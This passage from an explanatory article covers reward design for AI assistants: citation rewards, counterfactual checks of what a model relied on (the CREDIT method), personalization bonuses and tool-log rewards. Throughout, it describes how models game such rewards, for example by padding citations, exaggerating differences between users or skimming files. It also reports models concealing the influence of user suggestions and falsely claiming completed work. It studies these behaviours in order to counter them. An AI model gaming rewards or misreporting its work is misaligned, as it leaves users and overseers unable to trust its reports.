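A model can easily game this reward by citing more text. In the example of the two matching coffee articles, the advice has a probability of 0.95 with at least one of them and 0.05 with neither. Citing one article scores log 0.95 − log 0.95 = 0, because the other still supplies the advice. Citing both scores log 0.95 − log 0.05, or about 2.9. The longer citation is arguably right here, but the same reward can lead a model to cite large amounts of surrounding text. Chuang and colleagues found that plain training on the winning citations increased the average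 citation from 84 to 153 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lowered quality on one dataset from 64.1 to 60.5. When they padded the shorter losing citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer revealed the winner, quality rose to 71.5.

SelfCite compares citations for a statement that is already fixed, so the assistant can't raise its reward by changing the answer. With a reward for whole replies, the assistant could do so by copying an unusual phrase from article 2, which would make the reply improbable without the article even if the advice stayed the same. A developer should therefore measure whether the extracted recommendation changes when the source is removed. The developer should also include questions on which the source ought to make no difference, and penalize the assistant if the recommendation changes on those.

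Khan and Bhuyan propose running their planted-words test during training and deducting points whenever the assistant's citation follows the planted words. The test needs no model judge, but nobody has yet trained a model this way. An assistant that always cited the first passage would escape the penalty whenever the words were planted in another passage, so training would also need to check that the cited passage supports the answer.

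### Training an assistant to report what it relied on

Another approach is to make the model's account of what it used accurate without changing its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models short factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and had them end each reply with a line naming what they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of the four reruns.

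When a suggestion influenced them, nine of the eleven leading models tested disclosed it in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71 percent, but it also credited the user in 65 percent of cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

The researchers' method, CREDIT, trains a model on its own replies after correcting only the final line to match the reruns. The table shows Qwen3-8B's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of its accuracy on influential suggestions and its accuracy on non-influential ones. Guessing scores 0.50.

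| Version | Balanced accuracy of the final line |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.49 |
| Told to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 |
| Trained to admit the influence in its reasoning | 0.50 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

The shuffled labels taught the format but not the facts, so the improvement came from the counterfactual tests. The model trained on its reasoning learned to admit influence in that reasoning, scoring 0.74, but it never did so in the line that the user reads.

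The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule that credits the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. It is useless when every answer matches the suggestion, and on those cases CREDIT raised the score from 0.49 to 0.77.

The trained model missed 14 percent of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14 percent of the others. If one suggestion in five is influential, then out of 1,000 suggestions the model would correctly credit 172 and wrongly credit 112, so only about 61 percent of its disclosures would be right. About 96 percent of its statements that it relied on nothing would be right. Zhou and colleagues warn that readers may take such a statement as proof, and recommend rerunning the model when the stakes are high.

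Training on one kind of context doesn't automatically carry over to other kinds. When a model was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for reporting its reliance on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of context helped with some new kinds, but barely with notes in the system prompt, where a developer might well put stored facts about the user. CREDIT also doesn't remove the context's influence on the model's answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B was right 59 percent of the time before training and 57 percent after.

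### Rewarding adaptation and recorded work

To reward adaptation to the user, a developer could collect replies for two people who differ in one fact and grade each reply for both people. With *J* as the judge's score for how well a reply suits a person, the bonus would be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(y_A, A) + J(y_B, B) - J(y_A, B) - J(y_B, A)\right]$$

where *y* is the reply written for person *A* or *B*. Suppose *A* is vegetarian and *B* eats everything. Risotto scores 9 for *A* and 7 for *B*, and chicken scores 1 for *A* and 8 for *B*. Recommending risotto to both earns (9 + 7 − 7 − 9)/2 = 0. Recommending risotto to *A* and chicken to *B* earns (9 + 8 − 7 − 1)/2 = 4.5. A program would first have to strip out phrases such as "since you're vegetarian", or the judge might reward the label instead of the dish.

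An assistant could game this bonus by exaggerating differences, for example by answering every question from a retired police officer with a crime story. Some of the pairs should differ only in a fact that is irrelevant to the question, and the assistant should lose points if the substance of its reply changes. The bonus should be added to an ordinary quality score, since two replies can differ greatly and both be poor. Random links between traits and preferences, as in the benchmark by Spohn and colleagues, offer a cleaner reward for style but don't work for facts such as diet.

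For procedures, the reward can be based on the tool log. A program counts the files the assistant opened, regardless of what it promised. This check takes little compute and is hard to pass through claims alone, but an assistant can still pass it by opening each file, reading one line and moving on. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened even if the assistant read only one line, which is reasonable in a test but risky as a reward. Planted errors make skimming less likely to earn the reward, provided that the assistant can't predict where they are. The reward should also be higher for "I opened 41 of the 50 files" than for a false claim to have opened all 50, because if both earn zero, the assistant has no reason to admit that the job is incomplete.

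### Telling the assistant to mention less

After training, the quickest remedy is to instruct the model not to mention stored facts unless they matter. This takes almost no effort and can reduce clutter, but it may change only the wording. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped most of its needless references to the user but kept most of its slant toward the user's opinions.

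A user who reads "since you favor pragmatism, here's a critical view of Hegel" can ask for a neutral one. Without the opening phrase, the same slanted answer looks neutral.

Checking that stored facts are accurate and relevant doesn't solve this. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) selected test questions for which the retrieved memories were accurate and relevant. Adding the memories still lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 percent, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory. The questions came from benchmarks built to expose memory failures, so the drop is probably smaller in ordinary use.

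Ning and colleagues give the example of an assistant with a stored memory that its user is a cardiologist. The memory should affect how technically the assistant explains a new treatment guideline, but not which treatment it recommends when the user prefers treatment A and the patient's test results favor treatment B. Their system has the model generate other tasks in which each memory might come up, specify what the memory may and may not affect in the current task, and then check its answer against those limits. This takes extra steps for every retrieved memory.

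A simpler instruction can draw the same distinction: "Decide whether this fact should change your recommendation. If it should, apply it and say so. If it shouldn't, answer as you would for anyone." Someone still needs to change the fact and check whether the recommendation changes, because models may not know what influenced them. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to name only information that had changed its answer, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

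### When display is worth keeping

Removing every visible sign of attention would also remove things people need. For example, a correct citation lets a reader check a claim even if the assistant already knew it. To avoid implying that its answer came from the cited article, the assistant can say that it answered from general knowledge and that the article supports the answer.

Restating a request can expose a misunderstanding before it does any damage. If someone asks for a container "under 30", an assistant that replies "I'm assuming you mean 30 euros, including delivery" gives them a chance to say they meant 30 centimeters. Repeating "you want a container under 30" wouldn't help, because it adds no interpretation for them to correct.

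Naming a personal fact is most useful when the fact is old, uncertain or sensitive and has changed the advice. If an assistant says "I've left out meat because you told me in March that you're vegetarian," the user can correct the record. The user also learns what the assistant has stored about them, which they may want to know even when the advice is good. In a shared setting, though, the same sentence could reveal something private, so it may be kinder to adapt the advice without comment and explain if asked.

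The table applies these points to five kinds of context. In each case, the assistant earns nothing for the display alone.

| Context | When to show it | What to test | What to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | The reader may want to check the claim | Does the passage support the claim, and does the answer follow a changed fact? | Support and influence, as separate scores |
| Limit on the output | The request is ambiguous, or the assistant can't meet it | Does the output meet the limit, and what happens without the limit? | Meeting the limit |
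| Required procedure | The assistant skipped a step, or the user can't see the log | Does the log contain each step, and did the assistant find planted errors? | Logged steps, errors found and honest reports of gaps |
| Stored fact about the user | The fact changed the advice, or the user may need to correct it | Does the advice change with the fact when it should, and stay the same when it shouldn't? | Better advice where the fact matters, and no change elsewhere |
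| User's suggested answer | The suggestion changed the assistant's answer | What does the assistant answer in several reruns without it? | A correct answer and an accurate report of what influenced it |
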